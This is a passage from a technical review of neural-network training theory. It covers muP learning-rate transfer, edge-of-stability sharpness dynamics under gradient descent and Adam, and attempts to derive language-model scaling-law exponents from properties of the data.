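The second row, which the paper underemphasizes, used no muP scaling and an ordinary warmup. Its best learning rate shifted by only a factor of two while the width grew 16-fold, and the widest model reached the lowest loss in the table. In Lingle's standard models, the best rate fell 16-fold over the same widths. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why the results differ, but how much the best rate shifts with width without muP evidently depends a lot on the training recipe.

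### The embedding learning rate

Kalra and Barkeshli approached the question from the other side, by asking which of muP's rules are responsible for its advantage. They first needed a way to score transfer, since a plot of loss curves leaves a lot to the eye. They fitted all the losses for a given set of rules with one formula, in which $\nu$ is the logarithm of the learning rate:

$$L(\nu;n)=L_\infty+A\,n^{-\alpha}+\tfrac{1}{2}C\,n^{\gamma}\left(\nu-\nu_\infty-B\,n^{-\beta}\right)^2$$

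The first two terms give the best loss at width $n$. The last is the penalty for missing the best learning rate, which itself settles down as $n^{-\beta}$. They derive three metrics from this:

- The predictability error is the mean squared gap between the measured losses and the formula. If it is large, extrapolating from small models is unreliable.
- The robustness exponent $\kappa=\alpha-2\beta+\gamma$ compares the penalty for a typical error in the learning rate with the loss that a wider model could still remove. If $\kappa$ is negative, such errors matter less and less as the model grows.
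- The asymptotic loss gap is the difference between $L_\infty$ and the lowest value among all the parameterizations they tried. It is there to catch rules that transfer well but train badly.

One study compared versions of muP and standard parameterization that differ in four ways. It tested all 16 combinations of these differences on 12-layer transformers trained with AdamW, sweeping the learning rate and weight decay at each width.

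| Setting | Standard | muP | Effect of switching this setting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding learning rate | $1/n$ | constant | Standard models match muP, and muP models become unstable |
| Output layer's initial variance | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | Negligible in standard models; muP models become unstable at small widths |
| Learning rate of normalization layers | $1/n$ | constant | Standard models become much less stable, and muP models hardly change |
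| Attention divisor | $\sqrt{d}$ | $d$ | $\kappa$ becomes positive in both |

Standard parameterization did better on these metrics than its reputation suggests. Its $\kappa$ was strongly negative, like muP's, and its asymptotic loss was slightly worse. Its predictability error was about three times as large as muP's because training was unstable near the best learning rate. Making the embedding learning rate independent of width removed the instability, and the standard models then matched muP on all three metrics.

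muP's derivation already implies that the embedding learning rate should not fall with width. If it does fall as $1/n$, embeddings at width 2,048 learn 16 times more slowly than at width 128 for the same base rate. It is easy to see why this would slow training down. It is less obvious why it would make training unstable, and Kalra and Barkeshli call this counterintuitive. They did establish that the early part of training matters most. When they lowered the embedding rate partway through a muP run, the final loss was higher by up to 0.1 to 0.2, and more so for earlier switches. Raising it early in a standard run removed the instabilities. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 behaved in a similar way, with the first layer in the role of the embeddings.

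Kalra and Barkeshli widened their models by adding attention heads of size 64, so the two attention divisors were 8 and 64 at every width. A constant factor of eight shouldn't affect how the best learning rate changes with width, yet it changed the sign of $\kappa$. They don't explain this effect, and they ran each configuration with a single random seed and capped the fitted exponents at 2. I would therefore put more weight on the embedding result, which is clear in the loss curves, than on exact values of $\kappa$.

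The study also can't show whether muP's $1/n$ learning-rate rule for the hidden and output layers is necessary, because all 16 combinations follow it. Even the baseline, Kalra and Barkeshli's standard models, divides the learning rate by $n$ in every layer, whereas the standard models in "Tensor Programs V" used the same rate at every width. The study does show that once the rule is in place, the most important remaining step is to exempt the embeddings from it.

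This fits with Everett and colleagues' finding that several parameterizations, including the standard one, allow transfer if each type of layer has its own suitably scaled learning rate. The standard initialization with such rates worked at least as well as full muP. Kosson and colleagues used this simpler version in their experiments.

### Whether the two explanations compete

The two studies' findings mostly don't conflict, because each study held fixed what the other varied. Kosson and colleagues never scaled the embedding learning rate with width in their transfer sweeps. Kalra and Barkeshli used independent weight decay in their main experiments, which keeps the product $\eta\lambda$ constant across widths. A model may well need both embeddings that learn fast enough and relative updates that don't shrink with width late in training. Both studies also suggest that early training is when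 muP's rules matter. Kalra and Barkeshli found that transfer under muP was unreliable when warmup was only 1% to 5% of the run, and much better at 10%.

The studies disagree about whether weight decay is essential. Kalra and Barkeshli report that their most stable parameterizations transfer reliably without it, and that it can't make the least stable ones do so. In runs of a fixed length, more weight decay made the losses easier to predict, up to a point, but raised the asymptotic loss. Kosson and colleagues trained for twice as many steps and found that the best learning rate shifted fourfold without weight decay. Seo and colleagues removed weight decay from a hybrid model and found that the loss changed by at most 0.4%, but they acknowledge that their 2,000-step runs were too short for weight decay to have much effect.

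The apparent contradiction with Zhou and colleagues, who found no gain from a separate embedding learning rate, may come from the narrow range of widths they tested. Their models had 550 million to 3 billion parameters and a constant ratio of width to depth, so the widths probably varied less than twofold, and a conflict that grows in proportion to width would be hard to see. They also found that attention scores didn't blow up with width in their standard models, but did when they removed the normalization of queries and keys. Newer architectures may therefore have removed part of the problem that muP was designed to solve.

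Haas and colleagues (2025) give a third explanation, for the related question of why networks tolerate higher learning rates than muP prescribes. According to Kosson and colleagues, Haas's group considered changes in alignment as the cause but rejected them in favour of the loss function, since cross-entropy keeps the last layer stable. Haas's group, like Everett and colleagues, measured the total change in the weights, so the disagreement over alignment may come from the choice of measure.

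Neither main explanation covers the third broken assumption, that the amount of data stays fixed as width grows. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, muP's best base learning rate drifted down with width. With more weight decay, $\kappa$ rose from negative values to about zero in most parameterizations. Scaling $\eta\lambda$ as $1/n^2$ to match the longer training reduced the drift but changed the shape of the loss curves. Kalra and Barkeshli leave open which rule is right.

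### Why small models are wide enough

The theory also doesn't predict how quickly the best learning rate converges as the width grows, which is one reason Simon and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fully explain muP's success.

The formula for the loss partly answers the puzzle left by the original experiments, in which the best settings converged quickly with width but the loss converged slowly. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in $\nu$. Suppose the best loss and the best learning rate both approach their limits as $n^{-1/2}$, and the curvature doesn't depend on width. If we make the small model four times as wide, its excess loss halves, but the penalty for using its learning rate on a very large model falls to a quarter. Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call this fast transfer. In the notation above, it requires $\alpha\le 2\beta$ when $\gamma=0$, so the learning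 rate doesn't have to converge faster than the loss.

That still doesn't explain why the best learning rate converges fast enough to be useful in real networks. Noci and colleagues (2024) found that under muP the sharpness stays nearly the same across widths during training. Simon and colleagues summarize this work and that of Ghosh and Hayou as showing that a few properties of the spectrum stabilize at small widths and approximately determine the best settings. This is an empirical regularity, and it leaves open why those properties stabilize at such small widths.

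The proofs cover much simpler cases. Hayou's proof applies to linear networks whose first and last layers stay frozen at initialization. For the first gradient step, it gives the limit of the best learning rate as width grows and the speed of convergence. For later steps, it proves convergence only if the loss has a single best learning rate, and it doesn't give the speed. Yaida's (2022) earlier analysis, which covers nonlinear networks, showed that the leading terms in the training equations don't depend on width under muP. The remaining terms can build up over long runs like those used to train language models.

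### What the successful prediction supports

The 100-step runs support the derivation, since its assumptions were roughly true there and the best relative update changed with width about as calculated. The long runs don't support it in the same way. The best base rate was off by a factor of eight when standard weight decay kept muP's scaling in effect to the end of training, but transfer worked when independent decay cancelled that scaling. A stable best learning rate in a long sweep, such as Lingle's, is therefore poor evidence that updates stay aligned with activations, because a rival account predicts the same result and also explains when transfer fails.

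muP's aim of keeping the relative change in a layer's output similar across widths has held up better than its assumption about alignment. With independent decay, Kosson and colleagues found that this change was similar at both widths in almost every layer they examined, and this was also the setting in which the learning rate transferred. They describe the link between similar changes and transfer as a heuristic without guarantees.

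In practice, the derivation can't be used to work out when the rule will hold, because transfer in long runs depends on weight decay, warmup, batch size and the optimizer, most of which the theory leaves out. With the Muon optimizer, for example, Kim and colleagues got the learning rate to transfer using muP rules adapted to Muon, but Seo and colleagues found that it did not transfer under Muon's own recommended scaling. Anyone who changes one of these factors has to check transfer again on small models.

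## Loss curvature at the stability threshold of gradient descent

In full-batch training, where every step uses all the training examples, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) tends to settle at $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Under muP, the sharpness also stays nearly the same across widths.

### Where the threshold comes from

Take a loss with a single weight, $L(x)=\frac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $S$ is the curvature. The gradient is $Sx$, so a step of gradient descent gives

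$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta S$. Once $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, and the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, landing farther away each time. With a learning rate of 0.02, the threshold is 100:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.8 | 0.01 |
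| 100 | −1 | 1 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 38 |

A quadratic loss with many weights splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpest direction diverges first. Classical theory approximates a network's non-quadratic loss with a quadratic around the current weights. The theory guarantees that each step lowers the loss if the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, and predicts divergence if the sharpness is above that threshold.

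### What happens in real networks

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with squared loss and, separately, with cross-entropy. They also trained deep linear networks, a transformer on text, and standard image classifiers on all of CIFAR-10.

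At first the sharpness rose, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. When it crossed $2/\eta$, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic approximation predicts, and the loss eventually jumped. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over long stretches. They named this regime the edge of stability. The sharpness exceeded $2/\eta$ by a tiny amount with squared loss and by somewhat more with cross-entropy.

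The best evidence that the learning rate sets the level at which sharpness plateaus comes from changing the rate partway through a run. When Cohen and colleagues cut it from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold.

Gradient descent can stay below the threshold, but training is then very slow. When a VGG network was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable learning rate would have to be below 0.0009. Training at that rate would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 it took at a rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5.

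The sharpness doesn't always rise to the threshold. It rose less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. In the infinite-width NTK limit, the Hessian hardly changes, so there is no progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training.

The value $2/\eta$ has no fitted constants, and theorists knew it long before these experiments. But they knew it as a limit on the sharpness for training to succeed, and classical theory did not explain why the sharpness would climb to that limit and stay there. Jastrzębski and colleagues came closer to predicting this in 2020, when they conjectured that SGD raises the sharpness for as long as training is stable. For full batches, their stability criterion reduces to $2/\eta$. They ran no full-batch experiments, so the 2021 results are a fair test of their conjecture. Simon and colleagues class the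 edge of stability as a simple empirical law, along with neural scaling laws.

### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the explanation in the next term of the approximation. Suppose the weights are a distance $x$ from a central point $\bar w$ along the sharpest direction $u$. The gradient there is

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS\,u+\tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

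The second term makes the weights bounce from side to side. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out. It points in the direction that increases the sharpness fastest, and gradient descent moves the opposite way, so the sharpness falls. Because $x^2$ is positive on both sides of the valley, these reductions add up, while the sideways steps largely cancel.

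Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Then, approximately,

$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta=\|\nabla S\|^2$ measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it.

For example, with $\eta=0.02$, $\alpha=50$ and $\beta=1{,}000{,}000$, the sharpness rises by 1 per step while the oscillation is negligible. At a sharpness of 105, the oscillation grows by 10% per step. Once the oscillation's size passes $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}=0.01$, the sharpness starts to fall. When the sharpness drops below 100, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle begins again. A continuous version of these equations becomes the classic predator-prey model after a change of variables.

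Damian and colleagues proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. They tested their equations on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, all trained with squared loss. The equations closely tracked the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. Some other runs, especially with logistic loss, violated an assumption about the fourth derivatives and needed a more general version of the equations. The proof also assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the threshold and that progressive sharpening occurs ($\alpha$ is positive).

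### Central flows

In practice, several eigenvalues usually reach $2/\eta$, and their interactions are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to predict each step and calculated the average path instead. The average of $x$ over an oscillation is zero, so the bouncing term drops out, but the average of $x^2$ is not. With one unstable direction, the averaged weights follow

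$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the oscillation. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ keeps the sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}$$

This differential equation is called the central flow. It follows the gradient, minus the component that would raise the sharpness. Below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow reduces to gradient flow. A more general version handles any number of unstable directions.

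The central flow predicts the path of the weights, the variance of the oscillations and the smoothed training loss. With one unstable direction, the smoothed loss should exceed the loss on the central flow by $\sigma^2/\eta$. In the numerical example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0001 and the difference is 0.005. The loss on the central flow never rises, which explains how training progresses while the measured loss fluctuates.

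Cohen and colleagues tested this on six architectures, three trained on CIFAR-10 images and three on a synthetic sorting task. In a vision transformer trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value about 700 steps later. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from gradient flow. Later in the same run, the predicted variance was also accurate for each of three unstable directions, even though the individual oscillations looked erratic.

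The central flow uses no constants fitted to the trajectories, but its derivation relies on one finding from earlier experiments, that the sharpness stops rising at $2/\eta$. The flow doesn't save computation, because it requires repeated estimates of the top eigenvalues and their gradients, which is feasible only for small networks. It is less accurate at large learning rates, after very large spikes and with non-smooth components such as rectified linear units. It is generally more accurate with squared loss than with cross-entropy.

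The original derivation of the central flow was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a regime in which the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. Two other models track the size of the oscillation instead of averaging it out. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the sharpness overshooting the threshold and then settling. The central flow cannot reproduce this because it holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$. On a two-dimensional test loss, *Rod Flow* (2026) closely follows gradient descent as it bounces out of a minimum that is too sharp.

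### The threshold for Adam

Momentum changes the threshold because it averages recent gradients, and gradients that alternate in sign partly cancel. Let $\beta_1$ be the weight on the old average. On the quadratic with one weight, the update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=\left[1+\beta_1-\eta(1-\beta_1)S\right]x_t-\beta_1x_{t-1}$$

At the threshold, the weight flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Setting $x_{t+1}=x_{t-1}=-x_t$ gives

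$$S=\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}$$

This is $2/\eta$ without momentum, $6/\eta$ at $\beta_1=0.5$ and $38/\eta$ at the common setting of 0.9.

Because Adam also divides each gradient by its typical size, the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling by these divisors. The formula is exact only if the divisors stay fixed, but Adam keeps changing them. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it still holds. In full-batch training, the preconditioned sharpness settled at the predicted value across different learning rates, values of $\beta_1$ and settings for how fast the divisors adapt. It also settled at or just above the corresponding threshold for each of eight adaptive optimizers, including AdamW. The exception was Adam at extremely small learning rates,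 where the preconditioned sharpness sometimes stopped rising before it reached the threshold.

The stability threshold constrains the network less under Adam than under plain gradient descent, because the ordinary sharpness often keeps rising. When the weights start to oscillate, the gradients grow, and so do the divisors Adam uses to scale its steps. Larger divisors lower the preconditioned sharpness even if the loss surface is no flatter. At a larger learning rate, Cohen and colleagues saw the ordinary sharpness fall too. For the same training speed, Adam ended up in much sharper regions than gradient descent with momentum.

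The original central flows paper covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, but not Adam itself. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds momentum and compares its model with runs on three architectures, with $\beta_1$ from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Noise from small batches

With the small batches used in most training, the sharpness usually stays below $2/\eta$. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, and that smaller batches led to lower sharpness. Cohen's later group saw similar behavior with Adam when training a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, where the preconditioned sharpness came close to the full-batch threshold only with the largest batches.

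Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, argue that SGD also has a threshold at $2/\eta$, but for Batch Sharpness, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. They found that training becomes unstable when Batch Sharpness reaches this threshold, even if the ordinary sharpness is lower.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculated how much lower it should be. Gradient noise with variance $\sigma_u^2$ along the sharpest direction adds about $\eta^2\sigma_u^2$ to $x^2$ at every step. For the oscillation to stay the same size, the rest of the update must shrink it, which requires a sharpness below $2/\eta$. Balancing the two effects gives

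$$S\approx\frac{2}{\eta}-\frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}$$

With the earlier example's numbers and a noise variance of 0.02, the sharpness settles at 98 instead of 100. Cutting the batch size to a quarter quadruples the variance and lowers the sharpness to about 92. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement on several types of network trained on CIFAR-10. However, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the noise all depend on the network and the data, so unlike $2/\eta$, this value cannot be calculated from the training settings alone.

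In full-batch theory, more momentum raises the stability threshold, but in the small-batch experiments in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), reducing momentum partway through training let Batch Sharpness rise to a higher plateau.

### Language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters trained mainly with AdamW. No simple formula gives the stability threshold for small batches, so they estimated it by simulation. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and continued training on the approximation at a range of learning rates. If the simulation started to diverge at learning rates close to the one used in the real run, they counted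 the model as being at the edge of stability.

They first had to remove another source of divergence, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, which make a quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate. These eigenvalues were small, usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one, and the real training remained stable.

With that correction, many checkpoints were at the edge, but not all. In one series of runs, models trained with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences spent much of training there, while those trained with 256 spent less. With still smaller batches, after the early part of training, the simulations stayed stable at every learning rate tested. Models also left the edge when the learning rate fell, and after a large enough drop they did not return. A peak learning rate of 0.04 was about ten times the estimated threshold on average, and rates that high gave a worse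 final loss. These results suggest that training is often at the edge, at least for models of this size. This test is weaker than the full-batch one because it compares the learning rate with a simulated limit instead of a number fixed in advance.

For larger models, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a substitute for sharpness that needs fewer than ten forward passes. It reports progressive sharpening and the edge of stability in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tests the expectation that sharpness rises when developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining. It uses a different substitute measure, which rose in all five language models studied. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) extends the question to the Muon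 optimizer, with models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilization and central flows explain why the sharpness stops at the threshold, but both take the loss surface's $\alpha$ as given. Cohen and colleagues write that progressive sharpening "remains theoretically unexplained". Without an explanation, nobody can calculate whether or when a run will reach the threshold. The VGG network's peak of 2,227.6, for instance, had to be measured.

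Two papers partly explain the rise in sharpness for simple models. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a very small classifier rises past $2/\eta$ from certain starting points. It rises because some training examples move closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves most. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a deep linear network exactly and traces the rise to label noise that is unequal across outputs. Experiments on realistic datasets support this result, but the paper describes the effect as a new form of progressive sharpening, and its theory does not explain the edge of stability.

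*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) examines when sharpness rises during training. Its experiments suggest that each model has a sharpness it tends towards, and that progressive sharpening happens only if the model starts below that level and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase. This would explain why some runs never reach the edge of stability, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate that level from the architecture and the data.

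## Deriving scaling-law exponents from the data

Nobody can calculate in advance how sharp a network's loss surface will become, and test loss presents a similar problem. It usually follows a simple curve as the training data grow, but the constants in that curve come from measurement:

$$L(D)=E+B\,D^{-\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training data, and $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss is the reducible loss, and $\alpha$ is its scaling exponent. A similar law, usually with a different exponent, describes how loss falls with the number of parameters $N$.

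With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the reducible loss by about 21% ($10^{-0.1}\approx0.79$). Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with only eight times as much for an exponent of 1/3.

Developers can fit $E$, $B$ and $\alpha$ to small training runs and extend the curve to a larger run. This needs no theory and has been very useful for planning large runs. Deriving $\alpha$ before anyone fits it is much harder. Developers would also learn from a successful derivation what they would have to change to make the exponent larger.

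### The measured exponents are uncertain too

Testing a derivation requires a reliable measurement, and for language the measurements disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from the irreducible loss, $E$. Suppose $E$ is 1.7 and ten times as much data halves the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.5, so the exponent is 0.3. The total loss then falls from 2.7 to 2.2. Drawing a straight line through these two totals on logarithmic axes, without subtracting $E$, gives an exponent of only 0.09.

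Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit can lower the exponent by more than a factor of two. This omission probably explains much of the gap between two well-known results for language models. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI fitted their data without an irreducible loss and reported a data exponent of 0.095, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in the Chinchilla study, included one and reported 0.28.

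Even the 0.28 estimate is uncertain. Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.37 when they refitted the Chinchilla data with the same formula after dropping five outliers. Separate fits for each model size mostly gave exponents between 0.3 and 0.6, and the results also depended on which range of the data they fitted. Some published results may therefore support a theory that predicts an exponent of about 0.3, but they don't test it precisely.

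### Dimension, spectra and skills

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the parameter exponent from geometry. They assume that a network maps its inputs onto a surface with $d$ dimensions, the data manifold, and uses its parameters to divide this surface into small cells. With $N$ cells, each has a side of about $s=N^{-1/d}$. If the network fits a flat piece to a smooth target in each cell, the error is proportional to $s^2$. Squared loss is then proportional to $s^4$, as is the reducible part of cross-entropy, so

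$$L-E\propto N^{-4/d}$$

In 20 dimensions the exponent is 0.2. Halving the side of every cell cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16 but takes about a million times as many parameters.

The formula has no fitted constants, but $d$ must be measured. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network, by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions but only 0.8% farther in 90, so large dimensions are hard to measure accurately.

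When students learned from random teacher networks with 2 to 19 input features, the measured dimension was almost exactly $4/\alpha$, as predicted. For GPT-type language models, the known exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that $4/d$ is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, since a target with simple structure can be easier to learn, and the language models satisfy this bound. But if the true parameter exponent is closer to 0.35, as in the refitted Chinchilla data, the formula would imply a dimension of about 12, which is even further from the measurement.

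Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, connected this argument to kernels. Suppose that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the target draws on all the features at random. With $D$ examples, kernel regression learns roughly the first $D$ modes, and the loss is the sum of what remains:

$$\sum_{i>D} i^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{D^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

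Eigenvalues that fall as $i^{-1.3}$ give a scaling-law exponent of 0.3. On a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel fall at a rate set by $d$, so the exponent is proportional to $1/d$. A researcher can compute the spectrum of a fixed kernel directly from data, but networks that learn features can have a different exponent.

Bahri and colleagues also predicted an exponent without measuring the data. If a model of fixed size approaches a smooth limit as its data grow, the remaining gap in loss should shrink as $1/D$. If the dataset is fixed and the network gets wider, the gap should shrink as one over the width. They observed exponents close to 1 in both cases, across several architectures and datasets. However, this regime covers only the approach to a limit set by the other resource. In the regime that matters for scaling up, where more data or width still reveals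 new detail, teacher-student networks followed the $4/d$ rule, but the relationship was less clear for convolutional networks on standard image datasets. Merging image classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the inputs or switching datasets changed it a lot. This supports the idea that the inputs largely determine the exponent, even if their dimension alone does not predict it.

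In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced smooth manifolds with discrete skills, called quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the $k$-th skill is useful with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a network with the first $K$ skills has loss proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$, by the same sum as before. If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, the parameter exponent is $\alpha$. If learning each skill instead takes a fixed number of relevant examples, $K$ grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the data exponent is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

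This prediction requires a list of a language model's skills and how often each is useful, which is harder to define than a dimension. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law that matched the measured scaling exponent.

The relation between the two exponents is a better test because it doesn't require a list of the skills. A parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, which is close to Chinchilla's original 0.28 but well below the refitted 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that the model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It suggests that adaptive optimizers may learn each skill in about the same time, which would make these two exponents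 equal.

The manifold and skill accounts may also be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a single model in which skills dominate the scaling in some regimes and the difficulty of approximating a continuous distribution dominates it in others. This makes the accounts harder to distinguish, since both allow many exponents.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

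In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived a data exponent for language models from two properties of the text. They propose that more data lets a model use words from further back.

The first property is how quickly correlations fade. For two tokens that are $t$ positions apart, the strength of the strongest correlation falls as $t^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise in the estimated correlations has a size of about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can detect the correlation only if it exceeds the noise, so the longest useful distance is

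$$t^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The second property is how much a longer context helps. Given the previous $t$ tokens, the uncertainty about the next one (the conditional entropy) approaches its final value as $t^{-\gamma}$. Putting $t^*$ into this expression gives

$$L-E\propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

With the values measured for one dataset, $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, a hundred times as much data extends the useful context about 14-fold, which cuts the reducible loss by about 57%.

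The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its useful context. If it learned this slowly, that slow learning would set the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption on contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at each context length approached its limit faster than the predicted overall rate. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernels.

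They trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The basic model had 98 million parameters, and for WikiText they also tried 274 million and 600 million. They retuned the training settings for each dataset size, so that data would be the limiting factor. The table compares the predictions with the exponents of the GPT-2-style models:

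| | TinyStories | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, longest range fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

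(The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

The predicted and measured exponents agree well, especially for the smaller datasets. At larger sizes, the TinyStories exponent falls below the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a deviation once the useful context approaches the model's maximum context length. Over the longest ranges, though, the intervals for the two datasets overlap, so the measurements only partly confirm that the exponents differ.

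A more demanding test uses the separate loss curve for each context length. Multiplying each loss by $t^\gamma$ and dividing the amount of data by $t^{2\beta}$ should make all the curves coincide. They did for the GPT-2-style models on both datasets, and the match got worse when the researchers moved $\beta$ outside its measured range. The LLaMA-style model was an exception, because its curves matched best with $\beta$ near 0.65, which would imply an exponent of 0.25, while its overall loss was compatible with 0.185.

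Cagnetta and colleagues describe the theory as having no free parameters, and they did not choose $\gamma$ or $\beta$ to match the overall learning curve. But they could not calculate $\gamma$ from word counts, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. They estimated it from the losses of trained language models, so making the prediction requires training some models first. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. For WikiText, the central estimate of $\gamma$ uses only three context lengths. The WikiText correlations also follow two different power laws, and the researchers used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens, the range that contains the useful contexts in their experiments.

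They also fitted the measured loss as a straight line on logarithmic axes without subtracting an irreducible loss, and they left the irreducible loss out when they rescaled the curves. If it is substantial, the measured exponents and $\gamma$ are probably both too small. The theory would then correctly relate two effective exponents over this range, but the true exponent in the formula could be larger.

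The useful contexts in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Nobody has shown that the same statistics control the loss of models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts longer than 100,000 tokens.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

All the derivations above trace the exponent to structure in the data, and most assume that the data contains a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether such a power law is necessary. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections. Neither the graph nor the walks contained any power laws, but the loss still fell as a power of both model size and the amount of data. When they fit curves to the loss against the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was about 24 times smaller than the best exponential's.

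They then trained the same kind of model on increasingly realistic text, using maximal-update parameterization throughout:

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
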